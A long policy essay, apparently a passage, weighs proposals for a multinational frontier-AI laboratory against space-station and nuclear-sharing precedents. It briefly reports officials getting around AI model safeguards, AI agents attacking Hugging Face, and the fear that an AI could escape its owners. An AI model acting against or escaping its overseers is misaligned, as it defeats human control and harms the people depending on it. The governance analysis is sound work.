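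Manufacturers already sell some protection against this. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted wherever an outsider might read it and decrypts it only inside protected hardware. The processor can also send a signed report of what software it is running. Nvidia offers a version on its recent AI chips. This helps protect against a remote hacker or a dishonest employee at a cloud company. But in 2025 academic researchers broke the protection on several leading processors by placing cheap devices between the processor and its memory. Manufacturers replied that they had not designed the protection to withstand such physical attacks.

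A government that controls the building can carry out that kind of attack, with good laboratories and as much time as it needs. Engineers can make tampering harder, for instance with sealed equipment that erases its memory when someone opens it. But by 2026, nobody had publicly shown that an AI data centre could keep a running model secret from a determined host government.

Off-switches might still defeat an open seizure if the founders noticed it quickly enough to erase the weights. A patient host would be more dangerous, because it could tamper with a few machines during routine maintenance, copy the weights and leave everything running. The other founders would still have their shares of the key and would have no reason to suspect anything.

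Spreading the data centres among nine countries would make it harder for the United States to take over the whole project, but would give nine governments a chance to steal a running model. MacAskill acknowledges that involving more countries could make information harder to protect. Keeping the most dangerous models at one or two sites would mean fewer governments could steal them, but would make every other member more dependent on the host countries.

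### Which ties would hold?

The high cost of breaking up kept the station together, but it won't necessarily do the same for an AI laboratory. A partner that left the station would lose most of what it had paid for. A country that left the laboratory with the model weights might keep the most valuable result of everyone's spending, so leaving could become more tempting as the partners invested more.

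Chip manufacturing would probably keep countries dependent the longest, because copying it takes many years and much expertise. It gives the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan leverage over China, and gives America's allies less leverage over the United States. Expiring licences could make every founder depend on the others, and would stop a breakout much faster. But they would work only until a government learned to get around them, and each host could spend years practising on its own machines.

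A laboratory could use both chip locks and control over the chip supply, so that a country attempting a breakout would lose the use of its existing chips within days and its supply of new ones for years. This is most realistic for a group of allies, who could agree on whose factories to use and inspect the locks together. China would depend on chips and locks that came mainly from the countries it feared, unless it could help design and make both.

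## Who would pay, and could it keep up with companies?

NASA spends about $4.1 billion a year on the International Space Station. In the third quarter of 2026, four American technology companies spent that much roughly every two days, mostly on chips and data centres. Governments could probably find the money for a joint AI laboratory if they thought their survival depended on it. They would find it harder to get the companies' staff and models, and to work at the companies' speed.

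### What the station has cost

A month after President Reagan announced the station in January 1984, NASA's administrator told Congress that the station could be in place within a decade for about $8 billion. NASA had only a conceptual design then, and the figure left out launch costs. In 1987 NASA raised its estimate to $14.5 billion. A General Accounting Office fact sheet that year listed costs the new estimate still left out, including $1.1 billion to $5.3 billion for 31 shuttle flights and up to $1.5 billion for an escape craft.

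| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 estimate | $8 billion, in 1984 dollars | Development only |
| 1987 estimate | $14.5 billion, in 1984 dollars | Development, with a larger reserve |
| 1991 estimate | $38.3 billion | Development, shuttle flights, ground facilities, staff and operations |
| 1995 estimate | $94 billion | Building and running the station, with $50.5 billion for the shuttle |
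| Spent from 1994 to 2013 | $74.4 billion | Development, operations, research and 37 shuttle flights |
| Spent by 2022 | $118 billion | The above, later costs and $11 billion on Freedom, the station's earlier design |

The last figure is almost fifteen times the first, but much of the difference comes from inflation, launches and two decades of running the station. GAO (1991) found that development cost alone, in 1984 dollars, rose from $8 billion to $12.3 billion in seven years, for a somewhat less capable station.

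Much of the later disagreement was about the shuttle. In 1998 GAO cited its 1995 estimate that the station would cost $94 billion, more than half of it for shuttle support. NASA had been quoting $30 billion to $40 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station to Cost $94 Billion, GAO Says*, Dana Rohrabacher, a congressman who supported the station, wanted people to disregard the $94 billion figure.

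Congress had capped the cost of a shuttle launch at $380 million, but GAO found that it was closer to $759 million, and other estimates went as high as $1.5 billion. At those rates, the 37 flights that served the station cost between $14 billion and $55.5 billion. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Extending the Operational Life of the International Space Station Until 2024* (2014) adjusted GAO's figure for inflation and estimated the total at $30.7 billion.

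The $118 billion comes from a 2024 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General. Another four years at $4.1 billion a year would bring the total to roughly $134 billion by late 2026. These sums are not adjusted for inflation, and they leave out what Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada have spent, much of it on goods and services that they barter.

### What companies spend on AI

Nobody publishes a total for what companies spend on frontier models alone. The nearest public measure is capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up every quarter. In January the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by the end of October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon's share, $220 billion, is more than NASA has spent on the International Space Station in four decades.

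In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. (Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion.) The table shows how long they would take to spend the cost of each project at that rate, about $2.3 billion a day.

| Project | Cost | Days of the four companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
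| The station for one year | $4.1 billion | 2 |
| NASA's spending on the station by 2022 | $118 billion | 52 |
| European CERN for AI, first three years | €35 billion ($42 billion if a euro is worth $1.20) | 18 |
| MacAskill's largest training run by 2030 | $1 trillion | 438 |

The table exaggerates the gap. The companies' spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and most of their AI chips will serve customers or train many different models. A laboratory would need only some of this. NASA's spending was also in older dollars, which bought more than today's. But the capital spending figures leave out salaries and electricity, which a laboratory would have to pay for.

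CFG puts the cost of its European laboratory at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, with some income from licences and renting out compute. When CFG published this plan in January 2025, it noted that Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. Microsoft plans to spend $170 billion in 2026.

CFG replies that the richest competitor won't necessarily win, and points to DeepSeek, which did well with relatively few resources. This is a good argument for funding research into trustworthy AI, but a weaker one for funding a laboratory that has to stay ahead of everyone, because a rich company can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips.

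MacAskill's proposal for Forethought uses a figure of $1 trillion for a training run, which assumes that runs keep growing as they have. His project's runs could cost several times more, and he acknowledges that investing even $1 trillion could be politically difficult. The founders would invest in proportion to their ownership, and countries that kept the rules would share a 10% stake without paying. If the owners of the other 90% paid for a $1 trillion run, the United States would pay $578 billion, its eight co-founders $167 billion between them, and outside buyers $256 billion.

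The American share of the laboratory's cost would be enough to pay for the International Space Station for about 140 years. The co-founders would cover only a sixth of the laboratory's cost, so most of any saving for the United States would have to come from companies and other countries buying in.

Private spending may not keep growing. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months (PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*). But Bank of America has also estimated that these companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027 (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

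A slump might be the best time for governments to start a laboratory, since chips would be cheaper and companies keener to sell. But voters might wonder why they should pay for something investors had given up on.

### Hiring, merging or seizing companies

NASA hired companies to build its share of the space station, but only governments wanted to buy a station, whereas AI companies have millions of customers besides governments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no international organisation runs a frontier AGI project and, as far as the public knows, no national government does either.

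Hiring a company would cause the least disruption. MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and thinks the chance to do much larger training runs would attract them. An existing team could start quickly, but the company would know far more about its models than the officials supervising it. It might also keep its best people on its own products unless governments banned frontier work outside the project.

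Deciding what to pay contractors would also be hard. As of 2014, 17 of NASA's 29 major station contracts reimbursed the contractor's costs, usually with a bonus for good performance. The largest, with Boeing, was worth $17.3 billion over twenty years. Auditors could not justify between $6.7 million and $13.2 million of Boeing's bonuses under the contract's scoring system, though NASA said the auditors had misread the rules. Governments would probably find it very difficult to grade the safety of a new kind of AI, given that NASA and its auditors could not agree on how to grade the maintenance of a space station.

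Merging companies would bring more of the staff and chips together, as Goldstein and Salib propose with OpenSeek. Bostrom describes a version in which one company buys its competitors. Governments could help by waiving competition law, subsidising the company and restricting other companies' access to chips. A single company could hold back a harmful product without a competitor selling it instead. But the owners would want a high price, researchers could resign, and a company without competitors might become complacent or dangerously powerful. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. A merger between American and Chinese companies would require each government to give up sole control of one of its best companies.

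Governments could instead use the law to commandeer computing power. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers when national defence requires it. Taking over data centres would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

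Commandeering existing data centres would spare a laboratory years of construction, but it would still need to find willing engineers, and businesses that relied on those data centres would have to go elsewhere. Investors might also stop paying for new ones. American allies would worry that the US government, which would control most of the chips, could later decide not to share them.

### Letting rivals buy shares

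Bostrom would rather leave AI development to companies and let the whole world invest in them, an approach he calls open global investment. An AI company based in the United States, for example, would sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. It would remain under American law, so the American government could still block a dangerous product or halt development. But the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could put data centres in several countries, which might seize them if the United States broke its promise.

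The main advantage of this arrangement is that it is close to how AI companies already work. Investors already fund such companies and courts already protect shareholders, so governments wouldn't have to create an institution quickly or find a trillion dollars in their budgets. Bostrom hopes that rivals who shared in the profits and some of the control would be less resentful and less willing to join a risky race.

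Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for ownership of the world's stocks is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For a national project owned equally by Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population, it would be about 0.96. Both are extremely unequal. A project run by something like the United Nations could be more inclusive, but he doubts that powerful countries would fund it or that it could move fast enough.

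Owning part of the company might bring little control. In Bostrom's illustration, shares come in three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and some investors might be able to buy only the first. Suppose the company had 900,000 shares of the first class, 90,000 of the second and 10,000 of the third, with each share earning the same profit. Chinese investors with 200,000 first-class shares would receive 20% of the profits but have 1.7% of the votes. Holders of the third class would receive 1% of the profits and have 85% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but the United States would have good reason to object.

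Dividends would also do little to reassure the Chinese armed forces. Shareholders wouldn't receive the model weights, and the American government could use the company's models for defence while forbidding their sale to China. China might not trust the promise about property either, since Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Bostrom's plan would ease jealousy over profits more than fear of attack. It also wouldn't create a joint laboratory in the usual sense, because the governments that bought shares wouldn't run the company together.

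### Could a joint project move fast enough?

The station's first module launched fourteen years after Reagan announced the project, and the partners took another thirteen years to finish assembling the station. NASA had planned to finish in 1994, then 1999, then 2002. Technical problems, two shuttle disasters and changes in funding contributed to the delays. For the 1988 budget, Congress cut NASA's request for the station by almost half and withheld more than half of the remaining money until June, which helped delay the contracts for detailed design.

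AI companies release new frontier models every few months. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's training compute grew about tenfold a year on average. At that rate, a laboratory two years behind the leader would deliver a model trained with a hundredth of the leader's compute. Growth may well be slower in future, but a fixed budget would still be a serious handicap. If the laboratory initially matched a company's spending, and the company then spent 84% more each year, the laboratory would be spending less than a sixth as much as the company after three years.

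Members would probably also want their money to go to their own industries. The European Space Agency, for instance, awards contracts to each member's companies roughly in proportion to what that country pays in. In the 1980s Congress feared that cuts to the American parts of the station would leave the United States as "a housekeeper and transporter" for its partners' laboratories.

The station could tolerate this kind of work-sharing because each country could build a separate module at home. An AI laboratory would lose time on every training run if it had to buy second-best chips or divide one team among nine countries. It could share out buildings, power plants and safety research more easily, since a delay in one needn't hold up everything else.

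Governments would be faster than companies at some things. MacAskill notes that they could order chips years ahead, commission power plants and waive planning rules. Companies also face delays. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Bureaucracy could still leave an international project behind unless its members stopped everyone else from building frontier models.

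### Would the law let foreign partners in?

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had to turn both off that Friday. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access. Officials had reportedly found ways to get around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic described the problem as narrow.

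The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off access for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. In the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. They also warned companies about the rule on "deemed exports", under which giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology counts as sending it abroad.

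An order like this would shut most of a joint laboratory's staff out of their own model. A Dutch researcher in Texas couldn't use it, and neither could her colleagues in the Netherlands, although their country had helped pay for it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as covering all foreign nationals, so citizens of allied countries would not have been exempt. The laboratory's voting rules wouldn't protect them either, because an American government department could act without asking the other members. Even an order that lasted a few months could leave the foreign partners one model generation behind.

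American controls on chips leave more room for joint work. They forbid companies to sell the most advanced chips to China but, as LaC News24 notes, do not stop Chinese users from using computing power remotely. So Chinese scientists could, in principle, use a laboratory's American chips over the internet. A control on the model itself would prevent this.

The founders could deal with this by having a standing licence for the laboratory's staff written into American law, so that the Commerce Department couldn't withdraw it by letter. Congress might agree to that for a few close allies with strict vetting, but it seems very unlikely to do so for China. The station's partners could each refuse to share sensitive technology and still carry on, because every agency had its own modules to work on. A joint laboratory couldn't do much if most of its members couldn't use the model. Bostrom's foreign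 shareholders would have a similar problem, since they could own part of a company and be forbidden to use its best product.

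## What do past attempts to share military technology show?

Governments have sometimes shared military technology with allies, usually when the leading country gave up little. Their boldest offers to rivals failed. If AI comes to determine military power, these attempts are probably a better guide to a joint laboratory than a civilian space station is. But a frontier model differs from a bomb, so some of the lessons don't carry over.

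### The bomb Britain helped to build

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States ran something close to a joint laboratory for the atomic bomb, but each country was keener to share when it was behind. British research was ahead in August 1941, when President Roosevelt suggested working together, and Winston Churchill was unenthusiastic. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), the United States had taken the lead by 1942. A British official then expected that the Americans would soon "see no reason for our butting in".

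Churchill persuaded Roosevelt anyway, and in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) the two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme and allocate scarce materials.

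The agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, at least on paper. In July 1945 the Americans asked for consent to use it on Japan, and Britain agreed with little discussion. Under the agreement, scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything, but the two sides would share the design and operation of large plants only by special arrangement. Nineteen members of the British project went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project and disliked the collaboration, gave them limited roles so that none of them saw the whole project.

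In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration on atomic energy after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the following April. In November 1945 his successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation", but the signatories soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Arneson, a State Department adviser, gives the American account in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. He reports that Britain wanted help with reactors for making plutonium. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the results. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. His officials also worried about putting such reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack.

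The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made sharing much harder, and Arneson still called it "the inhibiting factor" years later. Most members of Congress had voted for it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. In the UK Parliament's treaty records, the entry *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists the agreement as a government paper only in 1954. The Act also shut out Canada, although a 1946 Canadian letter in the State Department's published papers points out that Canada had given the Americans full information and had an American official permanently stationed at its atomic laboratory.

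Britain did have uranium ore that the Americans needed. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new ore equally, and it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. When the United States reopened talks in November 1947, four of its five aims concerned uranium. It got most of the ore, and Britain got an exchange of information on nine agreed subjects. The new arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto. Allies that control the supply of advanced chips might negotiate better terms, but the British case suggests that control over materials doesn't guarantee access to what a partner makes with them.

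Britain built its own bomb under William Penney, who began by collecting what the returning scientists remembered and had written down. It tested the bomb in October 1952. By then, spy scandals had ended the talks on resuming collaboration. One of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, had been a member of the British team at Los Alamos and had passed the bomb design developed there to the Soviet Union.

The United States was slow to loosen its legal limits on sharing nuclear information. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some restricted nuclear information to go to other countries, but the United States resumed broader sharing only in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. In effect, Britain regained access to American nuclear secrets only after showing that it could do without many of them. Current US law, published on the government's govinfo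 site, still bars such exchanges until effective international safeguards exist, apart from listed exceptions, including one for partners that make "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence.

### NATO's nuclear fleet

By the early 1960s, Soviet missiles could reach the United States, and its European allies wondered whether it would still risk American cities to defend them. The United States wanted to reassure them and keep West Germany from seeking its own bomb. It proposed the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet of 25 ships with eight nuclear missiles each, according to The Press' *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* (1965). Sailors from several countries would serve together on every ship.

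The allies would help to pay for and crew the ships but couldn't fire the missiles on their own authority. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, which draws on Dutch cabinet minutes, reports that the American secretary of state apparently made this clear to the Dutch foreign minister in 1963. The Dutch foreign ministry listed six advantages of the fleet, all political, while the defence minister called it "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable". In Washington, the fleet's keenest supporters were in the State Department, while Pentagon officials were sceptical, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*.

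An American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, spent eighteen months at sea with a crew from seven countries. Priest (2005), in *In Common Cause*, judges the trial a considerable success but sees long-term disadvantages in manning a ship this way.

Political agreement was much harder to reach. France opposed the fleet from the beginning and Britain preferred not to take part, according to the State Department's official history. In December 1964 President Johnson decided not to press for a binding agreement, then leaked the decision to the New York Times so that the fleet's supporters on his staff would have to obey it.

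The Soviet Union publicly opposed the fleet, arguing that it would spread nuclear weapons, above all to West Germany. In private, the Soviet leader Khrushchev may have been less worried. According to a speech by the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka, included in NATO's document collection *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), Khrushchev thought the fleet might tie West Germany more closely to the United States and keep it from getting its own nuclear weapons. Gomułka strongly disagreed. China might be similarly torn about an American AI laboratory that included Japan, since it could either restrain Japan or strengthen it.

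In December 1966, NATO settled for consultation by establishing the Nuclear Planning Group, which let allies discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons without owning any themselves. This was less than West Germany wanted, but it required little of NATO's members, and none had to hand over missiles.

### Radar aircraft with mixed crews

NATO's early-warning aircraft are the best example here of shared military technology. Their large rotating radar can spot distant, low-flying planes that ground radar often misses. Andrew Mueller, who commanded the unit that flew the aircraft, writes in *Capable, Ready and Relevant* (2013) that twelve countries agreed in 1978 to provide them. In a factsheet, NATO (2012) calls the programme its largest commonly funded purchase.

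NATO itself owns the aircraft, so ownership is shared more fully than on the space station, where each partner owns its modules. NATO's *NAEW&C Programme Management Organisation* lists sixteen full members and says the managing body answers to the North Atlantic Council, where all the allies decide by consensus. Day-to-day command is simpler. According to a NATO poster, a force commander sends out the aircraft on behalf of NATO's supreme commander in Europe. The supreme commander has always been an American.

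The arrangement has several advantages that a nuclear fleet lacked. Every member benefits from warning of an attack, and a member can't do much harm to the others with a radar picture. The United States didn't give up its lead, because it already had these aircraft and kept a larger fleet of its own. Members can also delegate the decision to send up an aircraft far more easily than the decision to fire a nuclear missile.

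Even so, the partners depended heavily on the United States. In 2023 they chose an American aircraft, Boeing's E-7, to replace the ageing fleet. The United States pulled out in July 2025, and the others dropped the plan that November, according to The Aviationist's *NATO Shelves Plans to Buy E-7 Wedgetail* (2025). The Dutch defence ministry said that without the Americans "both the strategic and financial foundations were lost", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Cancels Plan to Buy E-7 Wedgetails*.

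Eight months later, eleven allies chose Sweden's GlobalEye instead. They plan to buy up to ten, according to Janes. Small Wars Journal's *What NATO’s Radar Plane Decision Really Signals* (2026) attributes the choice to damage that the United States did to its own credibility. RUSI's *What does the NATO decision for Saab GlobalEye mean* (2026) finds the choice unsurprising, since there were few alternatives and many European members increasingly prefer to buy European. Either way, the sharing looks likely to survive the American withdrawal from the purchase. But the allies could turn to a company that already made a suitable aircraft, whereas they might not find a frontier model for sale if the United States left an AI laboratory.

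### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than two months before Truman signed the law that shut out Britain, his representative Bernard Baruch made the United Nations a far more generous offer. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect everything else, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

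The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban and destroy the weapons first and then work out how to check compliance. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and halt its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. That December, the UN's atomic commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

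Scholars still disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, also blames the growing Cold War, excessive secrecy, fears about sovereignty and domestic politics. Stalin was probably determined to have a bomb whatever the terms, so a fairer plan would probably have failed too.

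Boudreaux and colleagues contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They could therefore make a bargain in which neither had to surrender its arsenal first.

The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for MAGIC, the proposal for a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. It also points to a problem with MacAskill's plan, in which China would respect a limit on training while an organisation led by the United States kept working towards superintelligence. China would have to take the first risk, as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan in 1946.

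### Reagan's offer to share a shield

President Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would try to build a defence against nuclear missiles. Critics objected that a country with a working shield could attack without fearing retaliation. Reagan answered that he would share the technology with the Soviet Union and repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986.

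Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan would share missile-defence technology, and pointed out that the United States wouldn't even share its technology for milking machines. At Reykjavik, the two leaders discussed getting rid of all their ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev insisted on keeping missile-defence research in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share the shield, but the shield didn't exist yet. He was promising that some later president would hand it over once the United States had built it, just when it would be most valuable to keep. Congress could also have stopped him, as it had stopped the sharing with Britain. Goldstein and Salib distrust promises to share frontier models for the same reason. They propose joint ownership instead, which Reagan never offered, so his failure supports their objection but doesn't show whether joint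 ownership would work.

Reagan and Gorbachev never agreed to share a missile defence, but fourteen months after the Reykjavik summit they signed a treaty to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors to check compliance.

### A warning centre that never opened

In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile attack. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to exchange information about missile launches, so that each side could check an alarming signal against the other's data. At New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched for launches together in Colorado. That June, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up a permanent centre in Moscow.

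It never opened. The two governments argued about taxes on the equipment and liability for accidents, and their relations then deteriorated over missile defence. Later presidents promised to revive the project but did not.

The failure to build the warning centre suggests that fear is not the only reason rivals fail to share. Neither country would have given up a lead, each would have decided what data to pass on, and both would have been less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. The same governments had settled a similar question of liability for the space station in 1998, so they could probably have settled the one over the centre if either had cared enough. The station had astronauts waiting to use it and companies waiting to build it, whereas hardly anyone would notice the lack of a warning centre unless there was a false alarm.

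### Do allies with one leader share best?

The cases suggest that sharing works best among allies with one clear leader, and fails between rivals when one side must give up a lead or accept inspection before it feels secure. The table compares the cases with this pattern.

| Case | Partners | Who had the last word | Would the leader lose its lead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Allies | United States in practice | Partly | Worked in wartime, broke down in 1946, resumed in 1958 |
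| Nuclear fleet | Allies | United States | No | Abandoned |
| Radar aircraft | Allies | Consensus on management, American commander for missions | No | In service since 1982 |
| Baruch Plan | Rivals | International authority | Yes | Rejected |
| Missile shield | Rivals | United States until it shared | Yes | No agreement |
| Launch-warning centre | Rivals | Each country, over its own data | No | Signed but never opened |

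The first half of the rule is doubtful. The nuclear fleet had friendly members and an undisputed leader, but it failed because its benefits to the allies didn't justify the cost and the quarrels. A single leader can decide quickly, but it can also withdraw or change the terms, as the United States did with Britain in 1946 and with the radar aircraft in 2025.

The second half fits the Baruch Plan well and the missile shield fairly well, but doesn't explain the warning centre. It also matters that the successful projects met an immediate need. Britain and the United States feared a German bomb, and NATO had a gap in its radar cover. These six cases are famous ones rather than a fair sample, so we can't tell from them how often such projects succeed.

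Hatz's review includes a study by Ding of a more modest kind of sharing, in which the United States tried to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety and did not always succeed. More complicated technologies required each side to reveal more and to have more trust. This suggests that rivals could share a published AI testing method much more easily than a safety technique that requires engineers from both countries to examine the same unreleased model.

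### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield therefore leaves China out of his joint project. His main model is the F-35 programme, which the United States leads. A private company does most of the work, and allies belong to one of three tiers according to how much they pay. Allies in higher tiers get more technology, more chances to win contracts and earlier delivery. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

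The AI partnership would put its computing clusters in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. Washington would make the main decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who probably wouldn't have votes but could still complain or leave. Belfield thinks this would give them some influence, because the United States needs Dutch and East Asian companies to make chips and would like help with costs that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If the United States refused to include its partners properly, they could threaten to build a joint project without it, though he considers this very much a second-best option.

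He compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven measures. The partnership ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. It ranks second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, meant to contribute to a debate rather than settle it.

His precedents give the allies reasons to be careful. He notes that the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the atomic bomb after the Second World War. Turkey helped pay for the F-35 and made parts for it, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. A partner without votes has little protection against such a decision, even when the leader has a good reason for it.

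Much would depend on what the allies receive. Belfield suggests that they might use the model over the internet, or that licensed organisations in each country might hold copies of the weights. With internet access, the allies would be paying for something that the United States could switch off, which is uncomfortably like the nuclear fleet. Holding copies would be closer to the F-35, since each ally flies its own aircraft, but it would give spies more places to steal the weights from. Fuchs, a British citizen, is the example that worries people most, although Belfield adds that several of the other atomic spies were American.

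He also argues that China would be less afraid of a surprise attack from an allied project, because the United States would find it hard to persuade so many partners in secret. This would be more reassuring if the United States needed its partners' permission, but under his design it would host and guard the clusters and make the main decisions. The British veto of 1943 was stronger than anything he expects the allies to get, and it did not restrain the United States in 1945.

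In the last stage of the plan, the partnership could become the main place for verified agreements with adversaries. It would already be producing risk assessments and test results for its members, and could show edited versions to China, a more gradual approach than Baruch offered the Soviet Union.

### Part station, part weapon

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different. It offers ways to think about deterrence, mistakes to avoid, and proof that governments once seriously discussed handing a decisive technology to an international body. This is a sensible defence of the analogy, but anyone designing a laboratory still has to know which parts of the analogy apply to AI.

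AI is most like the space station in needing very expensive shared equipment, which partners can pay for together and use for civilian research. They would also have to run it continuously, which is a reason to have standing committees and an agreed emergency procedure. The radar aircraft show that armed forces can make such arrangements work too.

AI is more like a weapon in how much being first matters. Governments fear that a rival's lead could be decisive, so they restrict exports, vet scientists and expect spies. Ord, in a study included in Hatz's review, concludes that even security like that at Los Alamos would let key ideas leak, leaving rival teams close behind. A joint laboratory's members therefore shouldn't plan on having years to make their model safe before anyone else catches up.

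Atomic bombs had no commercial market, so in 1946 the United States could make its government the sole owner of bomb material without ruining an industry. Frontier AI models, however, are products that private companies build and millions of people pay to use. An AI version of the Baruch Plan would have to take over or close some of the world's most valuable businesses, which would fight it.

Governments can also weigh uranium and plutonium, and a country needs more of them for each additional bomb, while a second copy of an AI model needs only storage space. The best substitute is to count chips, and Belfield points out that their supply is in some ways more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each item of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors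 to detect, and counting them won't recover model weights that someone has already copied.

The last difference is that a bomb does nothing until a person uses it, while an AI model can act on its own. NATO could make its nuclear fleet acceptable to cautious allies by leaving the firing decision with one president. Members of an AI laboratory could agree just as clearly on who was in charge and still have a model that acted against all of them, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale when they attacked Hugging Face. This makes the laboratory more dangerous than a shared arsenal, but it also gives rivals a reason to cooperate that they didn't have in 1946. Chinese and American leaders each have cause to worry that the other country's AI will escape from its owners, whereas Stalin had no cause to worry that an American bomb would.

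## Would inspections or a smaller project do better?

As alternatives to a joint laboratory, two governments that fear each other's AI could inspect each other's data centres, ban the most dangerous kind of AI, or do safety research together while each builds its own models. The United States and China have mostly just talked so far, but inspections and a small research project look more achievable for them than a joint laboratory. Neither would give them joint ownership of the AI they are racing to build.

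### An inspectorate for AI

Most proposals for AI inspections start from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country that accepts its full safeguards declares its nuclear material. Inspectors check the amounts, fit seals and cameras, and return to check whether anything has moved. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can't physically stop a country from building a bomb, but it can give others some warning.

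*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes more and less intrusive forms an AI agency could take. The least intrusive would let countries report on themselves, as they do on emissions under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter agency could check whether each country has good safety rules and enforces them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for flying. The most intrusive would find large data centres and inspect them. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models such an agency would oversee.

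Inspections require much less of countries than a joint laboratory does. Each country keeps its own companies, chips and model weights, so they don't have to agree on who owns what or who casts the deciding vote. Ho and colleagues suggest that members of an inspection agency could give others a reason to join by refusing to import AI from countries the agency hadn't certified, much as governments keep out flights from countries that fail air safety checks. Members could also make access to chips depend on joining.

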